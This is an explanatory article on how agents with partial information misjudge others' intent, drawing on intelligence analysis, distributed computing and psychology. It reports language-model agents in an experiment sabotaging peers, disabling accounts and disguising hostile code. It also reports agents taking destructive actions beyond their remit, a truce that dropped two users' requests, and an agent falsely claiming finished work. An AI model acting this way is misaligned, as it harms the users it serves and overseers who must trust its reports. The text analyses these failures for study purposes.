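# How agents with partial views misjudge the intentions of others

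## Why partial views lead to wrong conclusions about intent

Judging intent from a partial view means working out why another agent acts as it does while seeing only some of its actions and little of what led to them. An agent is anything that observes, forms a judgment and acts on it, such as a person, a government office or a computer program. Intelligence analysts have long faced this problem when estimating what foreign leaders plan from scattered and sometimes false reports. A simpler form arises in distributed computer systems, where machines share a job and know about one another only through messages. More recently, the problem has appeared among language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands and carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. In any of these settings, an agent can pick one explanation early and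 treat it as known, although the evidence fits several.

### An experiment with conflicting instructions

An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows partial views leading to wrong conclusions about intent. The researchers knew what each agent was actually trying to do because they had written its instructions. In each episode, they ran three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held the backend (server side) of an application, written in Python. One copy had instructions to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

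The Rust agent might install its new version and later find the server running TypeScript, with nothing in its instructions to explain the change. Anthropic reports that all the models in the test quickly assumed the others were impeding their work on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting what they had built themselves. They disabled rival accounts, shut down rival programs automatically and disguised hostile code as something harmless.

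The agents were obstructing one another, and after the first act of sabotage much of the obstruction was deliberate, but they misjudged the reason for it. Each supposed saboteur was trying to finish a migration that its own user had requested, and the three requests could not all succeed. Because the conflict lay in the users' instructions, the agents could not remove it by defeating one another and could at most decide whose request would fail.

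Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one gave up, and by truce when every agent agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved at the four-hour limit. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two models of the more capable Mythos line settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

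In many of the successful episodes, the agents realized that the others had conflicting directives and were not hostile. They left apologies in files and in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. So although the agents did not know each other's instructions at the start, they could have learned them by sending a message.

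Mythos 5 was among the models that began by assuming deliberate obstruction, so its 98% truce rate measures recovery from a wrong conclusion, not skill at judging intent. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only afterwards reversed the lockout and made peace. A truce could also harm the users who had assigned the work. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The main complaint in the blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) is that two of three users lost what they had asked for in a settlement that none of them had seen.

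### What the experiment cannot show

Anthropic did not ask the agents for probabilities, so any statement about how sure they were rests on their transcripts and actions, and both are poor measures of confidence.

An action shows which side of a threshold an agent's belief lies on, but very little about how far it is from that threshold. Suppose an agent counts the loss from leaving a hostile peer alone as 10 and the loss from locking out an innocent one as 2, and suppose a lockout always works. If *p* is the probability that the peer is hostile, the expected loss is 10*p* without a lockout and 2(1 − *p*) with one, so the lockout has the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeds one sixth. An agent that is 20% sure of hostility will therefore act the same way as one that is 99% sure, and an observer who sees only the lockout cannot tell which of the two it came from. The numbers are invented,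 but the same difficulty arises with any pair of losses.

Transcripts add words such as "saboteur" or "colleague", which give some evidence of what an agent believes, though how much is uncertain. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of language-model agents with pairs of people making risky decisions together. The agents' statements about who was responsible for an outcome had little connection with how far they had compromised. This finding concerns responsibility rather than intent, but it is reason enough not to treat an agent's account of its own judgment as a direct reading of that judgment.

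A further limit of the design is that no peer was assigned to do harm. In all 120 episodes the other agents had conflicting instructions, so a model that always assumed good faith would have judged every episode correctly, even though a real attacker could easily exploit it. The experiment can therefore show needless suspicion, but not whether a model can tell hostile peers from harmless ones.

The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately set up the clash and gave the agents full administrative control of the machines. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions seldom occur together, that all the models came from one family, and that Anthropic released no code. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real deployment but did not describe the case. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides some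 evidence that milder versions of the problem arise without a staged fight. In its simulations, users had everyday tasks with a shared resource, such as a group food order or a common budget. Across four environments and models from three developers, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some agents made unsupported claims about other people. These results make it less likely that the trouble in Anthropic's experiment came only from the artificial setting, but because they also come from simulations, its real frequency remains unknown.

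### Terms

A *local view* is everything an agent has observed or been told. The Rust agent's local view contained its own instructions, the state of the server and the traces other programs had left there. It did not contain the TypeScript agent's instructions, and the Rust agent could not have learned them by reasoning alone.

*Intent* is the goal or instruction that explains why another agent acts as it does. The definition includes instructions because a software agent may do damage while faithfully carrying out a request that someone was entitled to make. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, suggests that two agents could cause a security incident merely because neither understands "the intent or authority of the other". Knowing that a peer wants the server in TypeScript is more useful if an agent also knows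 who asked for it.

A *model of intent* is an agent's working account of another's intent, which it uses to predict and respond to the other's actions. The Rust agent's model was roughly "someone is trying to stop me". This model correctly predicted that the interference would continue. But "someone has orders to install TypeScript" predicts the same thing, so the correct prediction was no reason to prefer the first model to the second.

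*Confidence* is the probability an agent gives to an explanation, whether stated or implied by its behavior. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. When a calibrated agent says something is 90% likely, it proves true about nine times in ten. Calibration can only be measured over many cases. If the Rust agent had put hostile intent at 90% in each of its 120 episodes, it would have been grossly overconfident, because hostile intent was the right explanation in none of them. An agent that answered "1%" every time would have looked almost perfectly calibrated on the same episodes without having learned anything about its peers, so a fair test needs some cases with hostile intent and some without.

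### Three separate errors

At least three things can go wrong between when the agents see an overwritten server and when they lock out a colleague, and each can happen without the others.

The clearest fault agents showed in Anthropic's experiment was choosing the wrong explanation. The causes may lie in the model as well as in the missing information. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of human-AI teams, cites earlier work on systematic biases that can lead such models to incorrect assumptions about an agent's intent. But a wrong explanation is not always a failing, because when an agent's local view is narrow enough, the best available guess will sometimes be false.

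Overconfidence is a fault whether or not the guess turns out to be correct. Suppose the evidence is about equally consistent with a saboteur, a colleague with another assignment, and a forgotten automated script. An agent that assigns a 95% probability to the saboteur is overconfident even if there is one. Anthropic found a similar problem in a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, where the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. The model was judging its own situation rather than anyone's intent, but it likewise held to a settled view despite contrary evidence.

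Finally, an agent can act wrongly even when its beliefs about others are roughly correct. In one transcript from the conflicting-instructions experiment, Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but then argued that an endless contest over the server might be worse. An agent that carried out the lockout for that reason would be attacking its peers despite having a roughly correct picture of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 records a related pattern: the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and in some of these cases measurements of its internal states indicated that it was aware of overstepping. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review of the wider literature, reports that language-model agents have trouble updating their beliefs and keeping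 their actions consistent with them. When an agent's beliefs are already sound, better inference will not help, and the remedy has to come from the rules or training that govern its actions.

### What three fields contribute, and where the comparison is weak

Intelligence analysts have the longest experience with hidden human aims. Having to explain their failures to governments led to names for recurring mistakes, such as *mirror-imaging* (assuming that others reason and value things as one does oneself), and to methods for considering several explanations at once. This experience is limited as evidence because the cases are few, none can be rerun, and sometimes nobody ever learns what the other side intended.

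Distributed computing has precise results on a much narrower question. When a machine stops hearing from a peer, it usually has to decide only whether the peer still works. The part of the system that decides this, the *failure detector*, may declare a peer failed after, say, five seconds of silence, although the peer may only be slow or the connection broken. A shorter wait catches real failures sooner but also causes more working machines to be declared failed. Engineers can measure both late detections and false alarms, and they can prove what no detector could achieve under given conditions. These results don't address intent, because a crashed machine has no motive. Even the protocols for machines that send false or contradictory messages only limit the damage that a bounded number of such machines can do, without determining why they send them.

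Language-model agents face both questions at once. The Rust agent had to ask whether its installation had simply failed and, if another party had replaced it, why. Such agents are easier to study than foreign governments because an experimenter can write their instructions, run the same situation 120 times and compare every guess with the truth. But the experiments are often artificial. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), for instance, tests agents in a social-deduction game where the hidden intention they must infer is little more than which of two similar words a player holds. According to its limitations section, this leaves out behaviour over time and social norms, which are central to judging intent in real systems.

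A lesson that holds in one field can also be wrong in another. Mirror-imaging, or assuming that others think as you do, is a classic error when an analyst in one country imagines the leader of another. But copies of one model do reason alike. In a separate Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave a new branch of code the same name. The Rust agent's peers had different instructions but thought in almost the same way, so if it had asked "what would make me behave like that?", it might well have guessed that they had been told to use TypeScript.

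### Errors towards suspicion and towards trust

In Anthropic's experiment, agents saw hostility where there was none, but a partial view can also hide hostility that exists. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking subtasks and passed these to other Claude agents. The harmful purpose was visible only in the operation as a whole, which none of these agents could see.

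Agents can also be misled by a member of their own team. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) examines teams of language-model agents in which a malicious member hides its intent by appearing to cooperate. In one illustration, the other members follow such an agent and write code for a different problem from the one they were meant to solve. The 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a less clear case. Anderson reports that agents reasoned they should continue partly because their peers were already doing it. He adds that these agents had probably begun to misbehave before they met the others, so they may have used their peers' example more as an excuse than as evidence of anyone's intent.

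A general instruction to be more trusting would have helped the three migrating agents, but it would also have made GTG-1002's work even easier. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from two further experiments, one with a lying source and one with facts divided among a group. In its view, making an agent more trusting or more sceptical in general fixes one failure but worsens the other. An agent needs to tell the cases apart and to recognise when it lacks the evidence to do so.

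To judge another's intent from a partial view, an agent must first establish what it cannot see, then list the explanations that the unseen part would permit. It can then weigh the evidence for each, combine its own observations with reports from others, and assign the result a probability that can be checked against later outcomes. It may have to give up an explanation it had adopted when new evidence appears. Often it must act before the question is settled, while the other party may be making guesses about it too. Training and testing a model for this kind of judgment comes last, because a test has to specify which of these steps it measures.

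## What an agent cannot know from where it stands

Researchers in distributed computing have a precise way to work out what a machine cannot know from its local view, because a program that treats a guess about another machine as fact can corrupt data. They mainly compare situations that look the same to that machine. The same method works for a person or a language-model agent.

### Indistinguishable situations

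In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define what it means for a machine in a network to know a fact. A *run* is one complete history of the system. At each moment of a run, a machine has a *view*, which can depend only on its starting information and the events it has observed since. Two moments are *indistinguishable* to the machine if it has the same view at both, even if they belong to different runs. The machine *knows* a fact if the fact is true at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one.

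Let *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*) be the view of machine *i* at time *t* in run *r*. Then *i* knows φ at (*r*, *t*) exactly when φ is true at every (*r*′, *t*′) for which *v*(*i*, *r*′, *t*′) = *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*). If φ is false at any such (*r*′, *t*′), *i* does not know φ at (*r*, *t*).

Suppose machine A asks machine B for a file at second 0 and has received nothing by second 5. At least three runs fit.

| What happened | What A has observed by second 5 | Result if A starts a replacement for B |
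|---|---|---|
| B crashed at second 1 | One request sent, no reply | The replacement takes over B's job |
| B is overloaded and will reply at second 8 | One request sent, no reply | Two machines do the same job |
| B replied at second 1, but the connection lost the reply | One request sent, no reply | Two machines do the same job |

A does not know that B has crashed, even in the run where it has. Better reasoning would not help, because A would be reasoning from the same record in all three runs. *Silence* (2018), a paper on what machines can learn from missing messages, points out that a machine that follows fixed rules does the same thing in all runs it cannot tell apart. If an action must never be wrong, the machine may take it only when it would be right in all of those runs. A language model that samples its output may act differently on two occasions, but the same input still gives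 it the same chance of each action.

Further observations can rule out some possible runs, though some help more than others. A reply at second 8 proves that B was working when it sent the reply. Continued silence never proves a crash, because a longer delay would produce the same silence. A third machine still in contact with B could reveal the broken connection, provided its message reaches A. Halpern and Moses use *distributed knowledge* for what someone with every group member's view could know, even if no single member knows it. The three migrating agents in Anthropic's experiment were in this position, since their instructions together contained the whole conflict.

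Even when A does not know, in this strict sense, which of the three runs is happening, it can judge some more likely than others. If B had crashed in 90 of the last 100 silences of this kind, A could reasonably put the probability of a crash at 90%. What A knows also depends on which runs count as possible. If the network's designers guarantee a reply within two seconds from any working machine, the second and third runs are ruled out and five seconds of silence prove a crash. If the guarantee is false, A will be certain and may be wrong. An agent that never considers that a colleague may have different orders also rules out a run, but without anyone's guarantee.

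### What Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved

The difficulty of telling a slow machine from a dead one also limits what a group of machines can do together. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no protocol can guarantee that machines will agree on a 0 or a 1 in every run if one of them may stop without notice. Each machine starts with its own value, and all machines that decide must choose the same value and cannot change it afterwards. Both outcomes must also be possible, which excludes a protocol that always answers 0.

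The proof assumes that the machines act without randomness, and that there is no limit on how slowly a machine runs or how long a message takes. The machines have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and they cannot detect that another machine has stopped. The other assumptions make a decision easier to reach. Every message eventually arrives, correctly and exactly once, no machine lies, and at most one stops. Only one machine has to reach a decision.

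The argument goes by contradiction, so suppose some protocol always decides. A *configuration* is the state of all the machines together with the messages still on their way. It is *bivalent* if either decision can still follow from it.

1. Some starting configuration is bivalent. If every start fixed the outcome, some starts would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing the starting values one machine at a time would then turn up two starts that differ only in the value of one machine, *p*, but lead to different outcomes. Now let *p* stay silent from the beginning. The others must still decide, since *p* may be dead. They observe the same things in both cases and so reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption.

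2. From any bivalent configuration, some order of events delivers a given waiting message to its recipient, *p*, and leaves the system bivalent. If no order did, there would be a configuration in which delivering the message at once fixes the outcome at 0, while one other step followed by the delivery fixes it at 1 (or the reverse). If that other step belongs to a different machine, both orders end in the same configuration, so the outcomes cannot differ. If it belongs to *p*, let *p* fall silent. The others must decide without learning which of the two *p* did, although *p* could still wake up and do either.

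3. Repeating the second step forever, with the machines taking turns and each receiving its oldest message, gives a run in which nobody ever decides.

In that final run, every machine keeps working and every message arrives. The machines remain undecided only because they can never rule out a failure.

Fischer and colleagues note that the theorem does not make agreement impossible in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works when a majority of the machines are running at the start and none fails later. The argument about identical observations, which the first two steps of the proof rely on, is the useful part for judging intent.

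### When observers disagree about the same machine

The machines discussed so far either worked or stopped, but real hardware can also keep running far below its expected speed. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collects 101 reports of such faults, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power. Engineers and operators wrote the reports from memory, so the reports are evidence that these faults occur, but not of how often.

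Huang and colleagues named subtle faults of this kind *gray failure* in a 2017 paper. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a later talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, attributes most major breakdowns in cloud systems to these faults. It calls a key feature of them *differential observability*, meaning that the system's failure detectors may detect no fault while the programs that use a component are having problems. For example, a machine with a failing disk might answer a short health check in a millisecond but need a minute to read a file. The monitoring program would report that the machine was working, while a program waiting for the file would report that it was broken.

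A colleague can look cooperative to one agent and obstructive to another because each has dealt with a different part of the colleague's work. Both agents' reports would be accurate about what they had observed, so the disagreement is weak evidence that either agent is mistaken or lying.

### How people judge with half the information

People often fail to notice how much they have not seen. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who honks at a stationary car ahead, then sees a mother with a stroller crossing in front of it. The driver who honked misjudged the other driver because of one missing fact, and did not sense that anything was missing.

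Their experiment tested this with 1,261 American adults, who read about a school whose water supply was running out. The school could merge with another or stay separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. Of these, 503 read the case for merging and 506 read the case for staying separate.

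People who read only one side rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did (estimated difference 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). They also felt just as competent to decide. But what they had read strongly affected their choice. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among those who saw only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who saw only the opposing case. One-sided readers were also more confident than the control group (0.71 against 0.65), although this comparison was exploratory. All groups expected most other people to agree with them.

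Gehlbach and colleagues predicted that people would keep their first recommendation after reading the other side. Most did, but the prediction failed because enough people changed their minds to bring the share recommending a merger close to the control group's. The topic was invented and few readers can have had strong views on it, so the result may not carry over to a dispute in which somebody already feels wronged.

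Older experiments answer the objection that the one-sided readers were hardly mistaken to think they had enough information, since they could not have known that the experimenters had withheld any. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of legal disputes and asked how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the experimenters told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background everyone had, and anyone could have guessed most of the other side's case.

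The students still leaned towards the side they had read. Those with the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those with the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who had read both sides predicted 11.3. Each student also gave a range meant to contain the true number 90% of the time. Students who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges (10.4 jurors wide on average) than those who had read both (11.1), which implies that they were more confident despite having less information. In a version with actors arguing on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 jurors to 5.

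Brenner and colleagues attribute the confidence to the coherence of one side's case, which the other side's arguments disrupt. This is worrying for judgments of intent, because an agent whose work somebody keeps undoing sees a very coherent story of obstruction. However, neither experiment asked about motives, and the differences in confidence were small.

### What coding agents miss about their partners

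Language-model agents that share a job can ask each other about what they cannot see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Each of its 652 tasks gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features.

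Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand to find out why the pairs had failed. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. With so few runs, the first figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and assigning a cause took some interpretation.

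The largest group, failures of expectation, involves facts that the agent could have known. Khatua and colleagues place a failure in this group when the partner had clearly described its work and the agent carried on as if that work did not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports a similar exchange. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain section to the partner's branch of the code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so.

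Broken commitments more closely resemble the three silent runs in the table above. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner was working on a separate copy and would have received the same message whether or not the check existed. The partner could have asked for the code itself, which the agent could not simply have copied out if it had not written the check.

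Newer models have the same trouble on harder tasks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests that called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded in 62% of these tasks. Two such agents, neither aware of the other, succeeded in 16%. The success rate was 26% when they were told that a partner existed and 20% when they had a shared message file, but neither improvement was reliable. The agents discussed the right code in most conversations, but about a third of messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before their first edit.

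When the researchers gave each agent its partner's request word for word, success rose to 56%. This suggests that the partner's instructions were much of what the agents lacked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the request, since the agents were also told to solve both problems together, and in 15% of these conversations one agent did all the work while the other withdrew.

Seeing more can make an agent more likely to overwrite another's work. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work one after the other and let some of them see the history of their predecessor's edits. Agents with the history overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents without it. In the transcripts, agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request and replaced them as failed attempts at it. Agents without it sometimes treated the same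 code as part of the program and built on it. The history showed who had changed what but not why, and the agents inferred the reason from their own instructions.

In larger groups, each agent has more to track. In a small trial on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues saw the success rate fall from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks together, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% to 43.1% on average, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Combining the agents' information in one place helped more than letting them talk to each other. Removing their camera images did no harm on average, so poor vision was not limiting them.

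### Tracking who knows what

An agent also has to work out what others have not seen. FANToM, a 2023 test by Kim and colleagues, consists of conversations in which people leave and return or arrive late, followed by questions about who knows what. Its strictest score counts a conversation only if the test-taker answers every such question about it correctly. In the original study, GPT-4 scored 12.3% and graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the material, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The remaining gap between models and humans is approximate, because the human figure comes from the original study and the rerun used a different grading method.

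The models sometimes attributed too much knowledge to a participant and sometimes too little. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left out a participant who had plainly heard the relevant remark, apparently because he had not confirmed it. A few of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, a speaker greets Nina as Elena, and Elena had heard an earlier story. The model answered that the speaker thinks Nina knows the story, but this counts as wrong.

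FANToM also gives the model the full conversation and asks it to set aside what each person missed. An agent with a partial view has to notice gaps in its own information, which is harder, so a high score on FANToM would not show that a model can do it.

### A procedure for marking what is missing

An agent can make the gap explicit before it judges anyone:

1. List who could have seen what, including which instructions each party received and from whom.
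2. For each explanation under consideration, write down what the agent would expect to observe, and pick out the observations that would differ.
3. Mark which of those observations are missing and who could supply them.

For the Rust agent that finds its server running TypeScript, the second and third steps might look like this.

| Observation | If a saboteur did it | If a colleague has other orders | If an old script did it | Does the agent have it? |
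|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server runs TypeScript | Expected | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| A user's account of the request behind the change | No legitimate request | A current request for TypeScript | An outdated request | No, but a human could give it |
| A reply to a message | Silence or a false excuse | Probably an explanation | Silence | Not until it asks |
| The timing of later changes | May follow the agent's own moves | May follow the agent's own moves | A fixed schedule | Not until it has watched for longer |

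The agent's only observation is what it would expect to see under any of the three explanations. Messaging the other party takes little effort and might quickly show that it is a colleague, but a saboteur could write the same friendly explanation. The user's account is better evidence because the party under suspicion does not control it.

The best support for such a list comes from the last experiment by Brenner and colleagues. Before predicting the vote, half of the students rated whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The question cut the gap between the two one-sided predictions from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. On average, the students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the original bias came mostly from not thinking about them. The experiment doesn't show whether the same prompt would help a language-model agent judge a peer.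 The prompt would need to ask for reasons as well as events, as the agents that misread their predecessors' edits show. If nobody can supply the user's account, the Rust agent should keep all three explanations open and report that it lacks that account.

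## Listing rival explanations before choosing one

An agent's *hypothesis set* is the list of explanations it is considering. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the agent can reason more carefully and still only reach the best of the wrong ones. The three migrating agents in Anthropic's experiment appear to have started with only one explanation, which was deliberate obstruction.

People rarely allow enough for causes that are missing from a list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked participants how often different problems would keep a car from starting. Participants given a full list attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group's list left out several common causes, so their figure for "all other problems" should have been nearly half, but it was only about 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.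 Hirt and Castellan (1988) objected that participants may have counted some of the missing causes under similar headings that remained, so the real error may be smaller.

### Explanations that come to mind first

Observers who assume that others think as they do, an error called mirror-imaging, can leave the true explanation off their list because they would not have acted that way themselves. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by longtime CIA officer Richards Heuer, gives an example from 1977, when American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy against whom South Africa could use such a weapon. South Africa later admitted that it had built six nuclear weapons.

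Experiments have found a similar habit in everyday judgments. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that roughly 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought that about a third would. Many later studies have repeated the result, but psychologists dispute how much of it is an error. Dawes (1989) pointed out that one's own choice is real evidence about what similar people will do. Krueger and Clement (1994) replied with experiments in which people gave their own choice too much weight even when they knew what others had chosen.

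Another habit is to see a central plan behind separate events. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see each other's behavior as more coordinated than it is, and Heuer later warned analysts about the same tendency. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the attack as an escalation by Moscow. Soviet accounts later showed that officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission.

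The evidence for this tendency comes mostly from such cases, which nobody can rerun. They show that the error happens, but not that it is more common than the opposite error of missing a plan that does exist. The Claude agents that carried out harmless-looking subtasks for the hacking group GTG-1002 made that opposite error.

People may also be too quick to assume that an act was deliberate. In *It's No Accident*, Rosset (2008) gave adults short descriptions of acts that are usually accidental, such as breaking a vase, and asked whether the person had done it on purpose. Those who had to answer quickly said "on purpose" more often. Rosset took this as a sign that people assume intention by default and need effort to correct it. Bègue and colleagues (2010), including Rosset, found a similar shift in men who had drunk alcohol. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) found no general preference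 for intentional explanations, so it is still disputed whether people have this default.

*Hostile attribution* is the narrower tendency to assume that someone who caused harm did so on purpose. In an experiment by Dodge (1980), schoolboys worked on a puzzle for a prize and then learned that an unseen boy had spoiled it. Each heard him do it deliberately, by accident, or with unclear intent. Aggressive and non-aggressive boys reacted alike when his intent was clear. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys behaved as if he had meant harm, and the others as if he had not.

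This result has held up better than Rosset's. Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2002) combined 41 studies with about 6,000 children and found that aggressive children attribute more hostility to others, though the strength of the link varied widely. These children may sometimes be right, because a child who is often attacked has good reason to expect hostility.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

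Engineers with detailed measurements can also start from the wrong explanation. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites, and on 18 November 2025 much of it failed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers first suspected a very large distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The cause was a change the company had made itself.

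At 11:05 UTC, staff changed the access permissions in a database. Every few minutes, a program queried this database to build a file of traits that help to recognize automated visitors. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software that handles traffic crashed if a file held more than 200. Visitors to customers' sites began to see error pages at about 11:28.

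Three observations pointed the engineers towards an attack.

- The errors came and went. The permission change was reaching the database one part at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had answered the query. The network would fail, recover and fail again, which the company describes as very unusual for an internal error.
- Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, although it ran entirely outside the company's own infrastructure. This was a coincidence, but some of the engineers thought that an attacker might be targeting both.
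- There had been a recent series of large attacks from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru, and staff in the incident chat worried that this was another one.

The misleading fluctuation stopped once every part of the database had the new permissions and was producing bad files. By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file had triggered the failure. At 14:24, they stopped the system from making new files and saw service recover when they tested an older one. They then installed a good file everywhere, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Cloudflare doesn't explain which clue first led them to the file, so the report is better evidence of what misled the engineers than of how they changed their minds.

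The engineers reasonably suspected an attack, since the company often faces them. They had less reason to treat the status page failure as part of the same event, because two unrelated failures can happen on the same morning. Nor did intermittent errors rule out an internal fault, since a change that is still spreading through a system can easily cause them. Asking what staff had changed in the half hour before the first errors would have put the true cause on the list, although this is much easier to see afterwards.

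### Heuer's procedure

Heuer designed the eight-step *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to make analysts consider several explanations side by side. The chapter that sets it out, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

1. List every plausible explanation, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but has not seen.
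3. Make a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Take one row at a time and rate how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation.
4. Reconsider the explanations and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence conflicts with them. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be mistaken or deceptive.
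7. Report the likelihood of all the explanations and not just the favorite.
8. Name future observations that would show that the conclusion was wrong.

The third step is meant to correct *confirmation bias*, the habit of favoring evidence for an explanation one already holds. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence fits sabotage will often find that it does, and may not notice that it fits the other explanations equally well.

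*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version in which ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and analysts add up only the negative ones. Suppose an agent has changed a setting in a shared file, and someone or something keeps changing it back. The observations and ratings below are invented.

| Observation | Sabotage | Colleague with conflicting instructions | Automatic process |
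|---|---|---|---|
| The setting has returned to its old value four times | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The reversals follow no regular schedule | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A colleague's account made the changes openly | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The colleague has not answered a message | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The observation in the first row would trouble the agent most, but it fits all three explanations, so step 4 removes it. Based on the other rows, an automatic process is the least likely explanation, and sabotage and the colleague are tied because the scoring rule ignores positive ratings, including the +2 for the openly used account. Estimating how probable each observation would be under each explanation keeps the information in those ratings.

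The tie depends on how the agent interprets two observations. Mediratta and colleagues found that about a third of the messages between their coding agents went unread. If the colleague has not read the message, the −1 for silence should be 0, and the colleague becomes the leading explanation. But if a saboteur has taken over the colleague's account, the −1 against sabotage should be 0 instead, and sabotage leads. The agent should therefore find out who controls the account before it does anything to the colleague.

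The −2 for an automatic process is also doubtful. A program that runs whenever the file changes, rather than at fixed times, could easily produce irregular reversals. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar mistake when they took intermittent errors as a sign of an attack.

The columns could be wrong even if every rating were right. They overlap, because a colleague with conflicting instructions may have written a script to restore the setting. The agent could avoid this by limiting the third column to programs that nobody now directs. The list may also be incomplete. For example, the agent's own tools may be restoring a backup, in which case no column is correct. A fourth column for "something else" would at least keep that possibility open, though the experiment with the car suggests that people would give it too little weight.

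### Trials with intelligence analysts

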